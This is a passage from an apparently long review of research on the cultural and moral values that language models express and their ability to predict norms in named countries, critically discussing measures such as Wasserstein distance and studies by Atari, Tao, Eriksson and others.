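The country closest to a model can depend on how we measure distance. Suppose a model always answers 5 on the ten-point scale. In country A, half the people answer 1 and half answer 9. In country B, everyone answers 6. The model is closer to country A if we compare its answer with each country's mean, but closer to country B if we average its distance from each person's answer.

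| Measure | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 4 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | the maximum | the maximum |

The model's average answer is the same as A's, although nobody in A gave the model's answer. The Wasserstein distance is how many points people's answers would have to move, on average, to match the model's, and by this measure the model is closer to B. The Jensen–Shannon distance depends only on how much the two sets of answers overlap, not on how far apart they are. Neither country's answers overlap with the model's, so this distance is the same for both.

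Some researchers instead use a correlation across questions, which shows whether the model and a country rate the same things high and low. A model that rated every act two points more justifiable than the Dutch would still correlate perfectly with them.

### The first studies of GPT

In *Which Humans?* (2023), the best-known study of this kind, Atari, Xue and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models the survey's questions and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared these with answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations. Across the 262 variables left after data cleaning, GPT's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

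In their main test, they first correlated GPT's answers with people's average answers in each nation, across all the variables. They then compared these correlations with a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations. The correlation between the two was −0.70, so the more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people. Squaring this gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance. Resemblance correlated even more strongly with national income per person, at 0.85.

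The −0.70 comes from the survey answers, although the abstract attributes it to GPT's performance on cognitive tasks. Those tasks were a separate test with a similar result. In one task, people choose which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. Westerners more often pair hair with beard, which is in the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which is used on it. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

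*Which Humans?* has apparently never appeared in a journal, and the website of Joseph Henrich, one of its authors, still lists it as a preprint. Other researchers have found much the same lean, and some have refined the explanation. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) used the Wasserstein distance to compare GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 questions with those from 64 countries and territories. They then entered all five parts of "WEIRD" into one regression. National income was the strongest predictor of resemblance (a standardised coefficient of −0.47 on distance), followed by being Western (−0.32). Education, industry and democracy added no detectable predictive power. The model also represented East Asia and Russia relatively well, so "Western" doesn't fully describe the lean.

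Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used only ten questions but covered 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The ten questions, on subjects such as God, abortion, trust and national pride, are the basis of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. A statistical method, principal component analysis, combines the answers into two scores. The horizontal score, x, runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance of diversity. The vertical score, y, runs from traditional to secular. Each country's average is a point on the map, and so is each model's, which gives

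distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²).

The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

However, the prompts told the models to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. An accurate answer would be near the world average, and most people live in places unlike Finland. The study may therefore partly measure how GPT portrays the average person rather than the values it would express without that instruction. GPT made a related mistake when Atari and colleagues asked it how an average person would complete sentences beginning "I am". It mostly listed personal traits, as Westerners do, whereas people in many other societies mention family and social roles.

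### Newer models

The lean toward self-expression values persists in newer models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the map study with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small Chinese ones. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were all on the self-expression side. Of the other two, Llama-3.1-8B wouldn't judge homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model for Arabic speakers, wouldn't answer the question about national pride.

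A model's exact position is much less certain. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, more than half the distance between Finland and Jordan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. The part of the West a model resembles also depends on the study. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models answering as a "typical person" among the Catholic countries of Europe.

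Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers (the variation across wordings and repeated runs) with the variation between models. The noise was larger in 42 percent of cases. This is a serious problem for ranking models by how Western they are, but less of one for the general finding. If all twelve models gave nearly the same Western answer, the noise would be large compared with the tiny differences between models, even though every model's answers were far from Jordan's.

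Chinese models lean the same way. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten American models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, and ten Chinese ones, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The models answered a questionnaire about moral concerns and 19 survey questions about which acts are justifiable. Both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. This skew was only about a tenth smaller for the Chinese models on the survey questions, and there was no detectable difference between the groups on the questionnaire.

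In one check, the average Chinese answers to the questionnaire matched individual Americans slightly better than they matched individual Chinese people, so answers can look American on this measure even when they come from China. But the skew toward Americans was substantially larger for all twenty models, so the measure can't fully explain it.

### Human rights as a yardstick

Many researchers treat the Western lean as a fault to correct. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether less Western-leaning models give more answers that violate human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to five models, including Qwen, a Chinese model, and BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters.

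The table's second column shows how strongly a model's resemblance to a country was linked to that country being Western (0 means no link). The other columns show the percentage of answers judged to violate each text.

| Model | Link with being Western | Universal Declaration | South-East Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
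| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

According to the published abstract, the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were "2% to 4% more likely" to violate human rights. The figures support this only if the percentages are read as percentage points and the models are compared with GPT-4. Compared with GPT-3.5, the model most strongly linked with being Western, Qwen was 0.1 points worse and BLOOM was 1.7 points worse. BLOOM did slightly better than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. These figures show that GPT-4 did well, but they are poor evidence that less Western models do worse.

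The judging was also too imprecise to measure such small gaps. The judges agreed with human labels on 91 percent of a sample of 150 answers, so their error rate was larger than any difference between models under the Universal Declaration. The percentages move in steps of about 0.3, which suggests roughly 350 answers per model, so the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM would be about 13 answers. Some of the "violations" weren't moral opinions. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, and the judges counted this against political rights, although the answer describes elections and doesn't approve of the practice.

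Zhou and colleagues conclude that resembling WEIRD countries isn't necessarily bad, and their examples support this better than their totals do. For example, BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man, which is hard to see as progress in representing the world's cultures. A model can also move away from Western answers without moving toward any other culture's, for instance by answering erratically.

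The other reading is that human rights texts are a contested standard. The Universal Declaration emphasises individual freedom and equality, which people in WEIRD countries also endorse more often in surveys, so a model that answers like people in those countries starts with an advantage. The regional charters have different emphases, such as collective rights in the African one and state sovereignty in the South-East Asian one, and the models rank differently depending on the charter used. The two human annotators also disagreed on 12 percent of the sample, including on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference. A defender of the standard can reply that governments in every region have endorsed such texts, and that a moral standard isn't wrong just because many people fall short of it.

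Both readings can be right. Human rights may be a good reason for a developer to prefer one default over another, but they aren't a measure of how well a model represents the world's societies. Many of the Atlas's societies that insisted on women's virginity would presumably fall short of the Declaration's articles on equality, but a model that reports their norm correctly shouldn't be scored lower for it.

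### Pretraining or later training

The lean could come from the pretraining text, from post-training, or from both. Tao and colleagues could only speculate about which, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained its later models. Open models allow a better test. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, which had only been pretrained, and post-trained them in stages. During post-training, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

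The first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, had the largest effect. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of this training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly increased neutral replies but raised supportive ones by 15 points. The next stage, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets expressed nearly the same values.

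WildChat's effect also shows how one company's model can become more like another's through training data, since GPT-3.5 often gave neutral replies to contested questions. If developers of Chinese models used similar examples, this might help explain why those models answer like American ones.

Bhatia and colleagues left the contribution of pretraining to later work, but there is some evidence that it matters too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that, among models that score answers during post-training, those built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion. The base models already differed in the same way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seven base models already distinguished five kinds of moral concern internally, and that post-training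 changed these patterns selectively.

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) takes the opposite view. It finds that models reflect the values of their makers' societies. It considers post-training the more likely source of those values, because companies are unlikely to have manipulated web text on a large scale. But web text can be lopsided without manipulation, since there is far more of it in English than in Javanese.

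Post-training shifts different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that it made Llama more likely to put a person's preferences above social norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norms. Post-training also seems to make answers more uniform. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models descriptions of individual survey respondents and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of the respondents' real answers. The Llama 3.1 70B base model's answers varied 1.22 times as much as people's. After the first stage of post-training, the ratio was 0.59.

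Most plausibly, a model learns a range of moral views in pretraining, and the first stage of post-training largely determines which of them it expresses by default. A more direct test would measure how far the model's default answers are from each country's average answers at every stage of training, but none of these studies appears to have done that.

### Resembling a country and absorbing its culture

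Tao and colleagues ran a second experiment that can test whether GPT-4o's place on the map means it absorbed the values of Finland or its neighbours. They asked the same ten questions again, but told the models to answer as someone born and living in a named country. Depending on the model, this brought the answers closer to the real average for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories, with GPT-4o at 71 percent. The table shows the five places where naming the country increased GPT-4o's error most, with Jordan for contrast.

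| Place | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o matched Finland far better by default than when the prompt mentioned Finland. If the default match came from having learned what Finns think, mentioning Finland should not have made it worse, so the match probably has some other cause. For Jordan, GPT-4o's default was very far from Jordanians' answers, but it could estimate those answers well.

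A model and a country can share a point on the map and still disagree about an issue such as abortion, because the two scores capture only 39 percent of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) also warns against relying on another assumption behind such tests, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others.

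The nearest country may not even be near. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten basic values such as tradition, power and benevolence. Their measure, a version of the Wasserstein distance, counts differences in both the average and the spread. For a single value it would be

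distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

The two countries that differed most were 0.484 apart, and most of the models were farther than that from even their closest country. For such a model, the closest country shows only the direction in which the model differs from all the countries. About 92 percent of the squared distance came from differences in average answers. The answers of 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than those of the people in any country. Some of the gap may come from the set-up, because the models answered across 625 designed scenarios, while the people answered in ordinary survey interviews. But Atari and colleagues had found a milder version of the gap in 2023, with GPT an outlier among the nations on two of the twenty main dimensions of their data.

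Safety training can make a model's answers resemble a country's without any text from that country. GPT-3.5 answered that a man is never justified in beating his wife, as did 91 percent of New Zealanders and 23 percent of Tajikistanis, according to Zhou and colleagues. That answer brings the model closer to New Zealand, but any training to condemn violence would have the same effect. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) warn that direct survey questions often draw neutral or safety-trained answers, which can hide a model's other leanings.

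National averages also hide differences between people in the same country. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports that, in Europe, models' answers are closer to those of richer and better-educated people, and to those of people in more Western countries. A model's answers may therefore be close to Finland's average partly because they resemble those of educated, well-off people anywhere, and Finland has many such people. This would fit the finding by Qi and colleagues that a country's income predicts how closely models resemble it better than whether it is Western.

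## How well models predict the norms of named countries

When Tao and colleagues named Jordan in their prompts, GPT-4o's answers moved much closer to those of Jordanians, so its default answers had not fully shown how well it could predict Jordanian views. Most researchers who test this ability have named countries, because surveys already record what people in many countries think.

### Early tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3

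Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested models that now belong to history: three sizes of GPT-2, an early version of GPT-3, and a still older model. All had learned almost entirely from English text. The GPT models were better at continuing a text than at answering questions, so Ramezani and Xu compared how probable they made two opposite endings of a sentence. For divorce in Egypt, the sentences would be "In Egypt getting a divorce is ethically right" and the same with "wrong". The score is

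log(probability of "right") − log(probability of "wrong"),

which is positive if the approving ending is more probable. They averaged this over five pairs of endings. One pair was "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". Because the method used only the probability of the last word, this pair measured how naturally "justifiable" follows "always" or "never", which isn't quite the same as whether the model leans toward approval.

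They then correlated the scores with people's average answers in two surveys, using 19 topics in 55 countries from the World Values Survey and eight topics in 40 countries from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.41 with the World Values Survey and 0.50 with Pew. When GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions instead, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.66. When the sentence named no country, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with the moral ratings of a group of English speakers, though those topics were easier because they included questions such as whether to kill people.

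The models predicted the norms of rich Western countries more accurately than those of other countries. Compared with the survey answers, GPT-3 overestimated how acceptable people outside the rich West find wife-beating and political violence, and underestimated how acceptable people within it find homosexuality and divorce. Ramezani and Xu suggest that the errors about violence arise because English texts often mention political violence together with certain countries, which may lead a model to wrongly predict that people there approve of it.

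They also trained GPT-2 further on the survey answers, using sentences such as "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]". Its correlation with World Values Survey answers left out of the training rose from 0.27 to 0.83, but its correlation with the English speakers' ratings fell from 0.80 to 0.71. Training on Pew's answers lowered the latter to between 0.61 and 0.67. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a larger model's correlation with those ratings might fall less.

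The retrained model also reached 0.76 on eleven countries whose survey answers Ramezani and Xu had left out of its training. Since it couldn't have learned these countries' norms from those answers, it probably learned which acts people condemn nearly everywhere, such as stealing, and which they widely accept.

### What a high correlation can hide

That result points to a problem with the measure. Each data point in these correlations is one topic in one country, so a model scores higher for predicting that people object to theft more than to divorce, as well as for predicting that people in one country object to divorce more than people in another. If differences between topics account for 70 percent of the variance in the survey answers, and differences between countries on the same topic account for the rest, a model that gave every country the world average for each topic would get a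 correlation of √0.7, or about 0.84.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) applied much the same method to about twenty models, including newer ones. Several open models had correlations near or below zero with the World Values Survey, including Llama-2-70B at −0.33. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o reached 0.54 and 0.50, but their scores aren't comparable with the open models' because the team asked these two for a number directly instead of comparing probabilities.

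In *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), part of the same team told models to recall the country's main norms on a topic, reason step by step, and then give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged five such scores. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.90 on the World Values Survey, and GPT-4o reached 0.89. The same GPT-4o had scored only 0.50 with the simpler prompt, so the prompt clearly matters, but it can't explain all the differences between the two studies. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.04 in the earlier study and 0.66 in *EvalMORAAL*, even though both figures come from comparing the probabilities of similar pairs of endings.

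The studies also treated missing answers differently. The earlier one counted "don't know" and "no answer" as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes a country look stricter if many people declined to answer. *EvalMORAAL* counted them as the midpoint, which usually makes such a country look more lenient. People probably decline most often on sensitive topics such as homosexuality, which are also the topics on which countries differ most.

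In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. A model that gave every country the same answers would produce a similar gap if those answers happened to fit the West, so the gap doesn't show that the models know Western countries better.

Models may make countries look more similar than they are. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared how much moral scores varied between countries. The variance was 0.075 in the World Values Survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in five small models, including two sizes of GPT-2. The comparison is loose because the models' scores were differences in log probabilities, which don't correspond naturally to points on a survey's scale. A better test would ask a model for estimates on the same scale that people used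 and compare countries on one topic at a time.

### The size and the pattern of differences

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, did both. They used the Global Study of Everyday Norms as their benchmark. In that study, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate certain behaviours are, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The study combines 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing and reading a newspaper, with ten situations, such as a party or a public park, to make 150 scenarios. Many of the scenarios concern manners more than morals, but they cover far more of daily life than the usual questions about abortion and divorce.

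Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give each scenario, and later asked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to do the same. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers. Before testing the three later models, they publicly registered the predictions, based on GPT-5's results, that these models would underestimate the differences between societies and do better on behaviour people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

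A model can go wrong about the size of the differences, the pattern, or both. Take one scenario and three societies, with two imaginary models:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Timid model | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Backwards model | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Two measures compare a model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. The correlation measures how closely the model matches the pattern of differences between societies. The size ratio is the standard deviation of the model's estimates divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 indicates compression, meaning that the model makes societies look more alike than they are. One model ranks the societies correctly but makes the differences only 40 percent as large as they are. Another gets the size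 of the differences right but has the strictest and most lenient societies the wrong way round.

Eriksson and colleagues calculated both for each scenario and averaged them over all 150. The last column of the next table gives a different correlation, calculated across the 150 scenarios within each society and then averaged over societies.

| Model | Size ratio | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios |
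|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

All four models predicted differences between societies that were less than half as large as those in the survey, and they predicted only weakly which societies were stricter. Yet they predicted very well which behaviours people in a given society consider more appropriate than others. Much of this ranking is shared across societies. In most of the world, for example, people consider laughing more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. This is why the pooled correlations in earlier studies could be so high.

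Noise in the survey explains little of the failure. The averages are based on a median of 54 people each, and even a perfect model would reach a correlation of only about 0.90 with averages that noisy. Correcting for this noise and for inconsistency in the models' answers raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. Correcting the size ratios for survey noise gives values between 0.47 and 0.54.

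The models understated the differences between societies but exaggerated the differences between behaviours. Within a society, their ratings of the 150 scenarios were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's, so they did not generally avoid extreme ratings.

Compression sounds like a fault to correct by stretching the estimates, but that would make them worse. If a model gets a scenario's worldwide average right, its squared error, as a share of the real variance between societies, is

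1 + k² − 2rk,

where k is the size ratio and r is the correlation across societies. For the timid model this is 1 + 0.16 − 0.8 = 0.36. A model that gave all societies the same rating would have k = 0 and an error of 1. Putting in the averages from the table gives about 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are rough figures, since the averages hide a lot of variation between scenarios, but they suggest that naming the society gained the models very little accuracy over assuming that all societies are the same. Stretching GPT-5's estimates until k equals 1 would raise its error to 1.46.

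The error is smallest when the size ratio k equals the correlation r, so a model with little information about a society should predict norms close to the world average. With correlations of around 0.3, size ratios of just under 0.5 are too large to minimize error. The weak correlation is therefore a more basic problem than the compression toward the world average, which is partly a reasonable response to it.

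### Kissing and newspapers

The accuracy of the models' estimates varied widely across behaviours. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing. The correlation was 0.12 for both using a mobile phone and bargaining, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The ranking of behaviours by correlation was nearly the same for the other three models.

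The survey had also asked people whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would call it vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The models did better on scenarios that more people called vulgar. This held after allowing for how much societies differed on each scenario, with partial correlations between 0.48 and 0.54. The models did not do better on scenarios that more people called inconsiderate or senseless.

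Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. Travel guides warn couples not to kiss in public in some countries, but presumably few mention where it is rude to read a newspaper. This explanation remains a guess because the study covered only 15 behaviours. If it is right, a test based on the Ethnographic Atlas's column on premarital sex might make the models look better than a test of less discussed norms would.

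### Rich countries and typical countries

All four models made smaller errors about societies with a higher Human Development Index, with correlations between error and index from −0.52 to −0.77. To calculate these errors, Eriksson and colleagues first removed any general tendency to rate a society too high or too low, then averaged the remaining errors over the 150 scenarios. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, similarly found that models asked to imitate survey respondents from 59 countries were more accurate for wealthier and more technologically advanced countries.

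Eriksson and colleagues found that models could predict norms better in developed societies without knowing anything specific about them. People in these societies tended to have more typical norms, and their average ratings varied more between scenarios. The models also spread their ratings widely, so they would fit these societies better. When the analysis accounted for both features, most of the link between development and model fit disappeared, and for two models all of it did. However, development and the spread of people's ratings are closely correlated (0.71), so the analysis can't fully separate their effects.

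They also calculated how much of each society's departure from the world average a model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The averages were between 0.18 and 0.29 for Western societies and between 0.26 and 0.44 for Asian ones, though there was a lot of overlap. African societies scored about the same as Western ones or slightly higher. So although the models' ratings matched Western norms better overall, the models were no better at reproducing what makes a Western society distinctive.

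### Asking in the local language

A model prompted in English might not use what it learned from Arabic or Turkish text, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey.

| Model | Size ratio, English | Size ratio, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
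| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

All four models made the societies look more different in local languages. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation rose about as much as the size ratio, but Claude Opus 4.6's size ratio doubled while its correlation rose by only 0.04. Some of the extra spread may come from the languages themselves, if a model uses the rating scale differently in Turkish than in German.

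Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the language of the question matters by asking about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came slightly closer to the surveyed differences when asked in each country's own language instead of English, but the improvement was within the margin of error. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not improve.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Eriksson and colleagues tested how closely each model's estimated differences between the two countries matched the surveyed differences. A slope of 1 would mean the model fully recovered them. The slopes ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. None of the models could usefully tell the two countries apart, and using Arabic didn't improve the results.

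In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested whether language alone would adapt GPT-4o-mini to its users, without anyone naming a country. They asked it 13 questions about whether acts such as tax fraud and abortion are justifiable, in the languages that survey teams had used in each country. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the number of interviews held in each language.

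The model's answers varied by language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries were also closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

The results differed by topic. The model condemned tax fraud and bribery almost completely in every language, more strongly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around those typical of Western countries. (Vicario and colleagues at one point describe the model as stricter than people outside the West on these questions, which conflicts with their report elsewhere that Westerners are more accepting.) On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's did.

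Comparing a model's answers across languages can't distinguish countries that share a language. This design uses the same Arabic answers for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Libya and Morocco, and the same Spanish answers for most of Latin America.

### The model's idea of America

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for default ratings, without naming a society, and compared these with each model's own estimates for the 90 societies. For three of the models, the default ratings were closest to their estimates for the United States. For Claude Opus 4.6, the closest match was Australia, followed by the United States. The gaps were small, between 0.11 and 0.20 points on a five-point range.

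The default ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey ratings. When Eriksson and colleagues ranked the 90 societies by how close their survey ratings were to each model's defaults, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The defaults closely resembled the models' predictions for Americans, but those predictions were partly wrong. A study that compares a model's defaults only with its own predictions for each country could mistake this resemblance for a close match with American norms.

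### Students, prompts and missing knowledge

The benchmark's main weakness is that none of its samples was nationally representative. On average, 70 percent of a society's respondents were students, and the average age was 28. However, the country averages for belief in God, freedom of choice and gender equality correlated well with those from representative surveys, at between 0.73 and 0.85.

Eriksson and colleagues report two further checks on whether their reliance on students explains the models' poor results. The students' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of all participants, but this is weak evidence because most participants were students. Better evidence comes from asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, which barely changed its correlation with the students' ratings (0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt). The poor results therefore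 don't come simply from asking the model about one group and grading it against another, though the models might still do better against a representative sample of all ages.

The wording of the prompt had little effect. The models still compressed the differences when Eriksson and colleagues asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was, or used a scale from 0 to 100. The original prompts lacked a space before the scenario, and adding one in part of the data changed little.

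The study can't establish whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it. GPT-4o's jump from 0.50 to 0.89 between the two earlier studies suggests that prompts can matter a great deal. The *EvalMORAAL* prompt asked the model to recall a society's norms before giving a number, but none of Eriksson and colleagues' prompts did. Reasoning alone didn't clearly solve the problem, since GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and did only slightly better than GPT-5.4, which didn't reason.

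Some evidence suggests that models' internal representations contain information about countries' values. *The Culture Within* (2026) measured how similarly models represent different countries internally, and compared this with how similar those countries' answers are in the World Values Survey. Over 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while geographical distance alone gave 0.25. But a model that represents which countries have similar values may still fail to predict how people in any of them would react to a specific behavior, such as singing on a bus.

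Models also seem to predict broad values much better than everyday norms. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict how people in 40 countries would answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models generally placed countries close to their latest surveyed positions. These models are newer than those in the everyday-norms study, which might explain some of the contrast. The task is also easier, because scholars and journalists have written at length about how religious or tolerant different countries are, and the map is well known. Placing a society accurately on that map is therefore not reliable evidence that a model captures the society's norms.

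### Norms in past decades

The entries in the Ethnographic Atlas mostly describe life before 1950, so a test based on them would also require a model to distinguish the norms of that time from later ones. Surveys don't go back that far, but they can show whether models' predictions reflect changes in norms over a few decades.

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,360 cases, from 72 countries, in which surveys asked the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. In Bangladesh, for example, 70 percent of people in 1996 thought army rule was a very bad way to govern the country, but only 39 percent did in 2018. Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to predict how the answers were divided in each year. They tested each model only on the three-quarters of questions and countries for which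 its predictions were most accurate when no year was given, to exclude those it had little information about.

The models gave much the same answer for both years. Where attitudes had changed noticeably, both predictions were closer to the real answers from the same one of the two years in 80 to 87 percent of cases. Each prediction was closer to the real answers from its own year in only 9 to 15 percent. When attitudes had changed a lot, the models usually got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change. They got the direction right 82 to 94 percent of the time on family life, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

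Naming a year improved some predictions and worsened about as many, but naming the older year helped on average when the change was very large. Without a year, predictions were closest to the newest survey in slightly under half of cases. Daryani and colleagues found a similar lag of several years on the values map, and the models rarely reproduced cases where a country had changed direction.

Everyday norms may be even harder to predict. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models to estimate ratings for twenty years earlier, and compared the implied changes with a survey of 26 societies from 2000 to 2003. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65 percent of scenarios, and the other three models did so for 46 to 52 percent. Guessing that people had become more permissive about everything would have been right 56 percent of the time.

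A model asked about a village in 1930 might therefore present the country's recent norms as those of 1930. Saha and colleagues' results suggest that adding the year to the prompt would help somewhat when norms have changed a lot, as they presumably have in most of the Atlas's societies. But the earliest answers in their data are from 1985, so it's uncertain whether the finding holds for half a century earlier.

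### What country surveys cannot reach

A model could predict every national average perfectly and still fail to capture how norms differ among peoples within a country, such as Hausa and Yoruba speakers in Nigeria. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, the Nigerian average combines interviews in English (55 percent), Hausa (28 percent), Yoruba (14 percent) and Igbo (3 percent).

The surveys also cover moral problems that arise under modern states, such as cheating on taxes or avoiding a bus fare. They leave out whether a killed man's brothers may kill in revenge, and whether an accidental killing calls for the same payment as a deliberate one. The societies in the ethnographic tables differed on such questions, and a model's estimates about kissing in a park are poor evidence of how it would answer them.

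Even the survey of everyday norms, broad as it is, took place almost entirely online, so it probably reached few people in small-scale societies.

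## A test built from a coded database of past societies

Researchers need a coded database to test language models on societies that no survey reached. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) built such a test from the Seshat database in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. They turned about 36,000 entries, on more than 600 past societies, into multiple-choice questions for seven language models. Few of the questions concern morals, but HiST-LLM is the closest test so far to one based on the Ethnographic Atlas.

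### From an entry to a question

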